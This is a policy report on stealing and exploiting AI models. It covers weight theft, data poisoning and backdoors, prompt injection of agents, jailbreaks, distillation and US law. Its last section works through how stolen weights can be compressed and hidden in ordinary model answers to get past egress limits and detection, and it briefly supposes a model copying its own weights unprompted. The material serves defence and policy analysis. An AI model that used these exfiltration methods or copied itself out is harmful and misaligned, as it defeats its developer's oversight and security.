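# Adversarial Exfiltration and Exploitation of AI Systems as a National Security Concern

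## AI models, their weights and the adversaries who want them

The United States government says foreign states and criminals are trying to steal the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to corrupt or hijack the AI systems that public agencies and armed forces rely on. A handful of private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, own most of the leading American models, so intelligence agencies now also have a role in keeping intruders out of company computers. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that those agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology and should put more resources into protecting AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

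An AI model is software that learns from examples how to do tasks such as recognising a tank or translating a sentence, without anyone writing out the rules. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the inside of such a model as layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. A training procedure runs the model on a very large number of examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time when the output is wrong. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

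### From training data to a drone's camera

Developers train a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability available at the time, on text, images and sound gathered from across the internet, after removing duplicates and harmful material. A thief can copy this dataset, which is expensive to build and may contain private information such as medical records. An attacker can also poison it by planting material that changes how the resulting model behaves. Data poisoning can leave a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The attacker may not need access to the developer's own systems. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) point out in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that many developers build on datasets and models other people have published, because good data is scarce and training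 is expensive.

Training has two main stages. Pre-training runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months and produces a model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines that model, partly by rewarding answers that people approve of and penalising the rest, and teaches it to refuse requests such as help with a weapon. A thief at this point can take mainly know-how, including the code, the training recipe and the record of which experiments failed. The weights are already exposed too, because developers save frequent snapshots of the unfinished model so that a broken chip does not force them to restart the run. Attackers can also tamper with training through the software it relies on. In December 2022 attackers inserted a malicious component into PyTorch, a free library that a great many AI developers use.

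The finished weights then go into a data centre, which Guo and Tomlinson divide into four zones. The storage zone holds the data and the weights. In the computing zone, chips load the weights into memory and do the calculations. The access zone connects the building to the outside world. Administrators control everything else from the management zone, which makes their accounts worth stealing. Encryption protects a file on a disk, but it protects less once the file is in use, since an ordinary chip has to work on the decrypted numbers. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to protect data and weights while the chip processes them.

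An intruder who wants to corrupt the model instead of copying it also has several ways to do so at the data centre. Attackers favour firmware, the low-level software that starts a machine up, because malicious code there can survive a wiped disk and a fresh operating system. A well-placed state could alter the hardware before delivery. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed a chip's memory to change the data it stored, sharply reducing a model's accuracy.

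Most people use the model through a public interface, either a chat window or a connection that lets other companies' software send it requests. Users receive the model's answers but not its files, yet a rival can collect enough answers to train a model of its own. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. Users' questions and documents also pass through the interface and are worth stealing. Attackers can also tamper with the service by wording requests to get around the developer's restrictions, or by flooding it with queries that take a lot of computing to answer.

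An AI agent is a system in which a model takes actions with tools such as a browser or an email account. In doing so, it reads much material that its user did not write. Some of that material may contain instructions, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. An attacker who hijacks an agent can take whatever the agent can access.

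A military sensor, such as a drone camera that detects vehicles, usually runs a smaller model built for that one task, though it too is trained on data to produce a set of weights. The weights are stored on the drone, so an enemy who recovers the wreck may also recover the model. An enemy can also use evasion, which means altering an input so that a model misreads it, for instance by painting a pattern on a truck.

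### Why the weights matter most

Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's computing, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 246 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, at a cost of about $490 million. In a separate analysis, the group found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

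The final training run accounts for only a small part of a developer's spending on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on training the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Anthropic's 2026 accounts fit this pattern at a larger scale. The company spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, and at most 27% of that went on serving customers, according to figures in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. In the third quarter it spent nearly $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

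Running a finished model costs much less than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so sixteen can hold a one-terabyte model with some room to spare. Using sixteen chips continuously for a year takes about 140,000 chip-hours, less than 1/1,700 of the chip-hours used to train Grok 4. At roughly $2 per chip-hour, the price implied by Epoch AI's estimate, that would cost $280,000. This rough estimate somewhat understates a thief's costs, since a frontier model may take up several terabytes and serving thousands of users requires many copies, but even a hundred times as much would be $28 million.

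The saving from stealing weights matters most to a country with good engineers but too few chips, which is the position US export controls are meant to put China in. Such a country would still need chips for training if it stole only know-how, but not if it stole the weights of a trained model.

Know-how arguably deserves nearly as much attention as weights. Epoch AI argues from its own figures that if most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. Know-how also helps with the next model, while stolen weights become more outdated every month. Security specialists concentrate on weights partly because weights are easier to guard. An engineer can leave with an idea in his head but not a terabyte of numbers, and moving that much data out unnoticed is hard, a point made in *Accelerating AI Data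 Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank.

Some of a developer's safeguards are in the weights, as learned refusals, and a thief can weaken these with further training. Others are outside the weights, including input and output filters, logs, and staff who look for abuse and close accounts. A thief who copies the weights is no longer subject to these. The developer can withdraw or repair a model that it runs on its own machines, but not a copy on someone else's.

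Theft is an even greater concern for unreleased models, which a company keeps for its own researchers, because outsiders have no other way to use them. Anyone can pay to use a public model and learn a lot from its answers. The Cipher Brief's 2025 opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* bases its argument on this difference, and adds that a thief could use distillation to move a stolen model's abilities into smaller, cheaper ones.

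### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security specialists sort harms by which of three properties the attacker has broken. Confidentiality means only people with the owner's permission can see or copy something. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission, so it still does what its owner thinks it does. Availability means it works when somebody needs it.

Stealing a model's weights breaks confidentiality, while poisoning data, planting a backdoor or editing the weights breaks integrity. Anthropic (2026), in its proposed framework for regulating advanced AI, counts both unauthorised exfiltration of a model's weights and malicious modification of them as a "Critical Safety Incident". The owner may not notice either kind of attack, because the original model still works after a theft and a backdoored model behaves normally until it encounters its trigger.

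An outage, by contrast, is obvious within minutes. In 2025 Gladstone AI, a consultancy that has worked for the US government, described an attack that might cost as little as $20,000 and disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. Gladstone redacted the details in the public version, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

Attacks do not always fit neatly into one category. Prompt injection usually breaks integrity first, when the agent obeys the wrong person, and then confidentiality, when it sends that person the user's files. Someone who rents a model and persuades it to help with a burglary has broken none of the three in the usual sense, even though the model's owner forbids that use. Statutes and company policies define these categories in their own ways.

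### The kinds of adversary

Lone hackers are the least equipped adversaries, but some still get in. According to IAPS, OpenAI did not report a 2023 breach to the authorities because it judged that the intruder was acting alone, with no tie to a foreign government. Criminal groups want money, or something they can turn into money, and tend to go after the easiest targets. In 2024, a group called NullBulge planted malicious code on Hugging Face and GitHub, where developers share models and software, and so reached people who had downloaded something useful.

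Companies want the abilities of a competitor's model without the cost of developing them. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese firms, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate 16 million exchanges with its Claude model.

Insiders are already past most of the security that keeps outsiders out. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two cases. A former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer who, prosecutors allege, had hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that people might apply for jobs under false identities to get its data,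 or might pressure existing staff, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Guo and Tomlinson also count AI agents as insiders, because companies now give them the kind of access they used to give only to employees.

State services have the most money and patience, and they can tamper with equipment in a factory or stay inside a network for years, which other adversaries mostly cannot. They also use AI as a tool. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that in September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 targets around the world. The group succeeded in a few cases.

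The US research organisation RAND (2024) grades attackers by resources on a five-step scale, from amateurs to the best-funded states. Knowing attackers' resources is often more useful to a defender than knowing their motives. In practice, the types of attacker overlap. An insider may be working for a foreign intelligence service, and a 2017 Chinese law obliges companies to assist state intelligence work, so American officials hesitate to treat Chinese firms as purely commercial.

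### Why governments care about a company's file

The simplest reason adversaries want AI models is that soldiers use them. In June 2026 the Department of Defense announced that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" and would give its forces systems from several, as Fortune (2026) reported during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Using several suppliers protects the department if one drops out, but it also makes the military depend on the security of several companies at once. An enemy with a stolen copy of a model could put it to military use. It could also search the model at leisure for inputs that make it fail, with no developer watching the attempts.

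In late 2026, the immediate worry for intelligence agencies is encryption. In early December the National Security Agency said that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a significant threat to it. A joint statement with other US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Foreign services may already be storing encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, a practice described in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). A model that can find weaknesses in encryption would be very valuable to a service doing this, as would the notes of the researchers who used the model.

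A model that is good at finding flaws in software can find them in the software that runs power grids, telephone networks and banks. In the spring of 2026 the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve reportedly held emergency briefings with bank executives about the cybersecurity risks of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. Infrastructure operators are also starting to put AI into their own systems, where the fear is sabotage more than theft, because a backdoor planted during training would be in every copy of the model.

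## What counts as exfiltration and what counts as exploitation

Exfiltration means removing weights, data, code or know-how from an owner's control without permission. Exploitation means making someone else's AI system serve the attacker's ends by corrupting, deceiving, hijacking or misusing it. Neither definition comes directly from a statute. Engineers, prosecutors and members of Congress have each written definitions for their own purposes, and an act that one group considers theft may be considered lawful by another.

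### The technical catalogues

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) revised its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning in March 2025. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle when the attack occurs, the property the attacker wants to compromise, and the attacker's access to and knowledge of the system. It covers predictive AI, such as a detector that labels vehicles, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot.

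Attacks on predictive AI break availability, integrity or privacy, which roughly corresponds to confidentiality in other areas of security. Evasion breaks integrity. Poisoning breaks integrity when the attacker wants the model to make a specific mistake, and availability when the attacker wants to make the model useless. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse, which covers cases such as persuading a rented model to help with a burglary. Prompt injection through material the system reads falls under availability, integrity and privacy, because the hidden instructions can stall an agent, mislead it or make it leak information.

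Vassilev and colleagues limit their taxonomy to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Copying a weights file with a stolen password doesn't do this, so the taxonomy's index has no entry for it. Anyone who used the index as a complete list of threats to AI would miss the theft that security specialists concentrate on. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, defines exfiltration more broadly in ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's goal at one step of an operation. The goal of exfiltration is to steal AI artefacts or other information about an AI system. Its techniques include ordinary hacking, coaxing a language model into leaking confidential material, and using an agent's own tools to send data out. They also include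 querying a model to reconstruct its training data or build a copy of it, so ATLAS can count copying a model as exfiltration even if the attacker never accesses the model file.

### Trade secret law

The United States has no specific federal crime of stealing an AI model. Prosecutors rely mainly on the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which protects trade secrets. Information qualifies if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because other people do not know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Weights on a guarded server, training code and records of failed experiments should all meet that test.

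The act creates two offences. Section 1831 of the federal criminal code covers economic espionage, which means taking a trade secret while intending or knowing that this will benefit a foreign government or its agents. An individual can get up to 15 years in prison. Section 1832 covers taking a trade secret for the benefit of anyone other than the owner, knowing that this will injure the owner, and the maximum is 10 years. Stealing the same files can lead to either charge, depending on whom the thief meant to help. Both sections cover copying and downloading, even if the owner still has the original.

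Owners can also sue under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, but they have to show that someone used "improper means", which include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and breach of a duty of secrecy. Congress expressly excluded reverse engineering, which is working out how a product functions by studying it, and this exclusion matters a good deal for distillation.

### What Congress told the Department of Defense and the NSA to do

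Trade secret law punishes thieves, whereas Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, deals with the defenders, in this case companies that supply the Department of Defense with AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), a copy of the text in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines "covered" technology as any AI or machine learning system the department acquires and all its components, including source code, weights, training data, details of the methods and algorithms, and the software used to check that the system is trustworthy.

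This definition extends protection to know-how as well as weights, but only for systems the department buys. It excludes a model that a company keeps for its own researchers, although theft of such a model would arguably do more harm.

Congress told the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework covering insider threats, counterfeit parts, data poisoning, tampering and theft, and to make it stricter where theft or tampering would do more damage. The strictest tier must give protection similar to that of national security systems, the government's term for computers used for purposes such as intelligence and military command. The Secretary must write the framework into the department's procurement rules, which bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered AI under contract. In doing so, the department must consider the harm of slowing AI development.

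Contractors have no new obligations until those rules change, and Congress set no deadline for changing them. The only fixed date was 16 June 2026, for a status update to the defence committees, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The firm adds that the department's existing cybersecurity certification for contractors began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and was not finalised until autumn 2025.

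Section 1512 concerns the department's own conduct. It gave the Secretary 180 days, which also ran out on 16 June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on the security of AI. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) names the threats the policy must address:

- model serialisation attacks, which hide malicious code in the file format used to save a model, so that it runs when someone opens the file
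- model tampering
- data leakage
- prompt injection
- model extraction
- jailbreaks, meaning ways of getting a model past its safeguards
- supply chain attacks

Data poisoning is not on that list, although the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) places it there. It appears in section 1513 instead. Evasion is in neither section, which is odd in a law about armed forces that use AI to analyze camera images. The Secretary could still include evasion, because the list is only a minimum.

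Section 1512 also called for a report by 31 August 2026 on how well the department protects its AI, including the risk from staff who use unauthorised software or models from foreign countries of concern. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the department met either date, because the report goes to the two Armed Services committees and the section does not require anyone to publish the report or the policy.

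Section 6601 requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop guidance to defend AI from "technology theft by nation-state adversaries". The guidance must identify weak points in advanced AI and the parts of the supply chain that would most help an adversary who gained access to them. The text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025) sets no deadline and lets the NSA issue the guidance at classified or unclassified levels, so the agency may have given it to selected companies without public notice. In September 2026 the NSA joined two other agencies in a public advisory on distillation, but that covers only one route of theft, far less than section 6601 describes. Companies have no duty to follow the guidance.

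Senator Todd Young's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill, was more exact than Section 6601. It defined covered AI by what it can do, with examples such as systems that match human experts in cyber offence or in biological, chemical and nuclear matters. It defined "technology theft" to include acquiring or replicating a model through "exploitation of public interfaces", which could include distillation. Section 6601 uses "technology theft" without defining it, which leaves the NSA to decide what it covers.

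### A legal definition of an AI security incident

The most detailed list of things that can go wrong is in a bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), or S.4656, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced on 2 June 2026. She would require companies that supply frontier models to the Department of Defense to report any "covered incident". For four kinds of incident the company would have 72 hours from discovery:

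- theft or exfiltration of weights, including credible evidence of an attempt
- attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information, systems or intellectual property, for instance through insiders or other deceptive means
- a compromise of the hardware, software, cloud or data supply chain
- poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, saved copies of a model, safety filters or monitoring systems

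It would have seven days to report a serious vulnerability or backdoor, or worrying behaviour it had not previously disclosed, such as a jump in a model's hacking ability. The Secretary could add other incidents. The department would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services committees.

Gillibrand's list mixes exfiltration and exploitation, which makes sense for a reporting rule because a company that finds an intruder on its servers often cannot tell at first whether the intruder came to copy the model or alter it. The bill also covers near misses, which matter little in a theft prosecution but a lot to a customer deciding whether to keep using the model.

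### Export controls on models

Export control is an older way of keeping technology from adversaries, and in 2026 the government briefly applied it to two AI models. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had created a category for the weights of the most advanced closed models. This was part of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. As the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explained at the time, the category at first covered models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, and exporters would have needed authorisation to send their weights to a broad set of countries.

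On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular firm that it needs a licence. The letter applied to the Mythos and Fable models and to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Officials were reacting to a reported jailbreak of Fable, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or contractual remedy.

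The letter was new in two ways, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department treated a model itself as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only weights. It also treated remote access as an export, although its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 had held that using software over the internet is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code. Members of Congress had a bill pending to give the department power over remote access, which suggests they thought it lacked that power. One Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

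The controls lasted less than three weeks. The department exempted some trusted organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and tell the government about malicious activity, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter as described in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* (Hindustan Times).

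The 2025 category for weights is gone too, formally repealed by a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule restricts advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. As of early December 2026, no export control category specifically covers model weights. But the department still has the powers it cited in June, and lifting the controls did not settle whether access to a model is an export.

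### Seven categories of threat

The table below takes its properties mostly from NIST and its routes mostly from ATLAS and the statutes.

| Threat | Target | Usual route | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | The file of trained numbers | Intrusion into a server, or a copy made by an insider | Confidentiality |
| Theft of data or know-how | Training data, code, designs, records of experiments | Insiders, intrusion, bribery | Confidentiality |
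| Copying through queries | A model's abilities, and sometimes its parameters | Very many queries through the public interface, often from accounts in false names | Confidentiality, though lawyers dispute it |
| Poisoning | Training data or model updates | Material planted in public datasets, tampered downloads | Integrity, or availability if the aim is to ruin the model |
| Evasion | The input a model reads while in use | An altered object, image or signal | Integrity |
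| Hijacking of agents | An agent and the accounts it can use | Instructions hidden in a web page, email or document | Integrity, then often confidentiality |
| Misuse of a stolen or jailbroken model | The model's abilities | Further training that strips out refusals, or requests worded to get around them | None of the usual three; NIST lists misuse separately |

Theft of model weights, data or know-how is exfiltration. Poisoning, evasion, hijacking and misuse are exploitation. Copying a model by querying it could be called either, or neither.

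### Eight cases

To classify a case, it helps to ask first whether anything left its owner's control without permission (exfiltration), and then whether somebody made a system work against its owner or user (exploitation). Legal analysis comes afterward because it often depends on facts unrelated to AI.

An engineer who has permission to read design files but not to take them out exfiltrates know-how by uploading them to a private account. The NIST taxonomy does not help classify this case because nobody has attacked a model. The criminal charge falls under section 1832 if the engineer meant to benefit a start-up, and under section 1831 if he knew the upload would benefit a foreign government. The leading example is the former Google engineer convicted in January 2026.

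*A rival queries a model through proxy accounts.* The developer's own servers sent the answers and someone paid for them, but the developer would have refused the rival had it known who was asking. Under ATLAS this is exfiltration if the rival is building a copy. The next part takes up the harder question of whether it is unlawful.

Someone hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page obeys them and emails its user's documents to a stranger. This is exploitation followed by exfiltration. The model's weights stay in place, and the victim is the user, who may not know the page contained instructions. NIST has a separate privacy entry for attacks that reach resources connected to a model.

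Suppose an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset, a collection of images in which a few carry a hidden trigger, and a developer downloads it and trains a model on it. This is exploitation, and it compromises the model's integrity. Laws about unauthorised access fit the case poorly because the attacker never entered the developer's network. Gillibrand's bill would require a frontier supplier to the Department of Defense to report the poisoning within 72 hours of discovering it.

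Painting a truck so that a drone's software reads it as a bus is evasion. It breaks the integrity of the detector's output even though nobody tampered with the detector. A plywood tank that would also fool a human observer is ordinary deception and does not belong in a separate AI category. Both are generally lawful in war because the law of armed conflict permits camouflage and decoys. The department can only respond by building a better detector.

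Copying weights from a server is the plainest case of exfiltration. ATLAS classifies it under ordinary cyber means, trade secret law should cover it, and it comes first in the list in Gillibrand's bill. Section 1513 would help only if the Department of Defense had acquired the model. If the thief then trains away the model's refusals and uses it to write malicious software, that misuse is a separate act.

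A state that downloads an open-weight model commits neither exfiltration nor exploitation, because the developer published the weights for anyone to take. Even the 2025 export category applied only to closed models. If the state then uses the model in ways the developer dislikes, the developer can do little about it, because developers lose control once they publish (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). It would be exploitation, however, if the state searched its copy for weaknesses and used them against companies that have built products on the same model.

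*A user talks a model past its safeguards.* Only an answer has left the developer's control, so this is misuse, a form of exploitation. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in the web page case. The terminology can mislead, because NIST's index uses "prompt injection" for what a user types and "indirect prompt injection" for instructions hidden in other material. A jailbreak is ordinarily a matter for the developer's terms of service, but in June 2026 one was enough to bring a worldwide export licence requirement.

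### Where the definitions disagree

Distillation is the hardest case for the law because the distiller takes only the model's answers. In *Learning or Extraction?*, Tiwari (2026) reviews the available legal theories and finds none sufficient alone. Copyright fails because American courts require a human author, and a model's answers have none.

A developer may have a trade secret claim even though its model's answers are public. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the defendants had hired a hacker to scrape 43 million insurance quotes from a public website, and a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect what no human could collect by hand may be improper means. A developer could argue the same about millions of queries, and could add that using accounts in false names is misrepresentation. The rival would answer that it had reverse engineered a product it paid to use. Tiwari regards it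 as an open question whether extraction within a provider's express permission can ever be improper.

Contract law applies more directly, because the big providers' terms forbid using outputs to train competing models. But those terms bind only the customers who accepted them, so a company that buys harvested answers from a broker may not have breached any contract. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, punishes unauthorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read it to cover people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, a description that does not fit a paying customer well.

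The security agencies avoid the problem by judging conduct and scale. In their September 2026 advisory, quoted in ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, they called distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" and objected to "malicious" campaigns "at an industrial scale". That description is reasonable, but a court would need to know where industrial scale begins. Some legal specialists think distilling a closed model is probably not theft by itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Is China Stealing American AI?*, which carries a Wall Street Journal guide to the dispute.

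Congress may supply its own definition. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, would identify and punish foreign entities that copy closed American models. It cleared the House Foreign Affairs Committee 43–0 in April, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. The bill defines a "model extraction attack" as querying a closed model to replicate it or train a competitor while getting around the owner's access controls, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283*. Because the definition requires evasion, a foreign company that signed up in its own name, stayed within the limits and trained a rival model on the answers would be in breach of contract but probably outside the bill.

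The name "model extraction" will cause confusion. Engineers use it for working out a model's parameters or inner structure from its answers, and a distiller needs neither. NIST's index lists model extraction only under predictive AI, so the entry doesn't cover the large chatbots that H.R. 8283 is meant to protect. Section 1512 also requires a policy against "model extraction" without defining it, so a Department of Defense official could read the term in the engineers' sense or as covering distillation.

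In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill's aim but wants the bill narrowed so that it does not discourage legitimate research. Her concern is fair, since researchers also query closed models in bulk, for instance to test their safety. A definition that requires evading access controls excludes most of them, but it could still cover a researcher who uses several accounts to get past a rate limit and then trains a small model on the results.

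A model's attempt to copy its own weights without human direction would be a covered incident under Gillibrand's bill, but it does not clearly fit under trade secret law, which depends on the thief's intent.

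## Calculations and experiments on copying a model's weights

Copying a model means transferring a very large file. A model with one trillion parameters (weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits, or about one terabyte. Sending it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

A limit on outgoing traffic is a useful defence against weight theft because a chatbot's legitimate output is small. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an ordinary user of a large language model (LLM) receives ten pages of text a day, about 30 kilobytes. A hundred million such users would receive 3 terabytes a day, an average of about 280 megabits per second. A developer could set the limit slightly above that without customers noticing. A thief who used the whole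 connection could still copy a terabyte of weights in eight hours, but all hundred million users would stop getting answers during that time.

The limit on outgoing data has to apply to the building's total, since small allowances for single machines add up. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and has each one send a ten-thousandth of the weights. At 1 megabit per second per server, a terabyte of weights would be copied out in 13 minutes. The limit also has to cover every exit, including the management networks and covert channels that IAPS lists in addition to the main network. It does not stop a technician from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, which can hold a terabyte.

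It does not fit in anyone's head, as know-how does. At 3,000 characters a page, a terabyte would fill more than 330 million pages.

### Shrinking the file

Developers already store models at lower precision to make them cheaper to run. A thief can compress the weights much further, because the compressed copy doesn't have to run as long as the thief can later rebuild a working model from it.

Brown and colleagues tested how far a thief could compress a model's weights before copying them out. Their method replaces small groups of weights with the closest match from a short shared list of patterns, then does the same to the remaining errors. After the theft, a little more training repairs some of the damage. They tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters, normally stored at 16 bits each. At 1.15 bits per parameter, a 14-fold reduction, the repaired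 model scored 54.9% on a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, against 56.5% for the original. At 0.58 bits it scored 48.4%, compared with about 25% for random guessing.

The repair used a billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that language models read and write), about 0.01% as many as the developer had used for pre-training. A thief with few chips could therefore make the same repair.

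The multiple-choice scores understate the losses. The model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, even after repair. A larger model, Qwen2-7B, fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at about 1.5 bits per parameter. Brown and colleagues repaired it with only 50 million tokens, a twentieth of what they used for the small model, so we can't tell whether its size or the limited repair caused the drop.

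They argue that larger models are probably easier to compress, which would make frontier developers' models easier to steal. As evidence, they compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, and found that the weights stayed close to the originals down to 0.1 bits each, a 160-fold reduction. But they measured only the distance between the original and compressed weights. They lacked the computing power to rebuild the model and test what it could still do, so the 160-fold reduction, the most alarming figure in the paper, is the least tested.

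Applied to the one-trillion-parameter model, compression changes the times a great deal:

| Bits per parameter | File size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
| 1.15 | 144 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 1.3 days | 13 days |
| 0.5 | 63 gigabytes | 8 minutes | 14 hours | 5.8 days |

The last row matches the 32-fold compression from 16 bits that Brown and colleagues assume in their theft scenario. They call this compression extreme, and it is slightly beyond the level at which the small model lost eight points.

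In that scenario the attacker is already on the server and can read the unencrypted weights. He can't plug in a drive, and the defender inspects everything that leaves, so he has to hide the data inside ordinary answers to accounts he controls. The time in days is

T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction left after compression, E the bits each user receives per day, N the number of accounts the thief controls, and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits, up to 200,000 accounts, and up to a tenth of each answer. With text alone, the most generous of those values give 6,000 days for the full model and 188 days for the compressed one.

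The calculation also assumes a 0.1% chance of detection per day. At that rate, compressing the weights raises the thief's chance of finishing unnoticed from about 0.25% to 83%. These figures depend heavily on the detection rate, which is a guess. At 1% per day, the chance with compression drops to 15%.

The type of output matters more than compression in this calculation. If each user also receives one image a day, stealing the uncompressed weights takes 118 days and stealing the compressed weights takes under four. Adding half an hour of speech per user per day cuts the time for the uncompressed weights to six days. A developer can respond by keeping the language model's weights on separate machines from those that produce images and sound, so that only text has to leave the machines holding the weights, as Brown and colleagues also suggest.

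Researchers tested three defences that change the weights themselves. One used extra training to make the weights harder to compress, but this raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10%. Another kept rearranging the weights, without changing the model's behaviour, so that fragments stolen on different days would not fit together. The researchers found that a thief can undo much of this rearrangement mathematically. They quickly recovered a usable layer, but rebuilding the whole model was much harder.

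They preferred a watermark, a hidden signature in the weights recording where and when that copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one chip, and it stayed intact through ordinary further training. They didn't test whether someone could deliberately remove it. A watermark can't prevent a theft, and it helps afterwards only if the owner gets hold of the stolen copy, which is unlikely if a state runs the model in secret.

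### Finding hidden weights in a model's answers

Rinberg and colleagues looked for a way to detect data hidden in a model's answers. For each token in an answer, the model gives every possible token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. If the developer records the seed, a second, trusted server can replay the same request and should pick the same tokens. A thief who hides data by choosing other plausible tokens will cause mismatches.

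Honest servers also cause mismatches, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. This can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. Rounding made about 2% of tokens uncertain in these experiments. The verifier therefore works out which tokens ordinary rounding could have produced at each position. If there is only one, the thief can't send any data there without risking detection, and if there are two, he can send at most one bit.

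Adding up those bits gives an upper limit on how much data a thief could hide, however he encodes it. For Qwen3-30B, the limit was under 0.5% of what he could otherwise send. At that rate, stealing one terabyte through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of one. Compressing the file to a sixteenth of its size would cut that to about 12 days.

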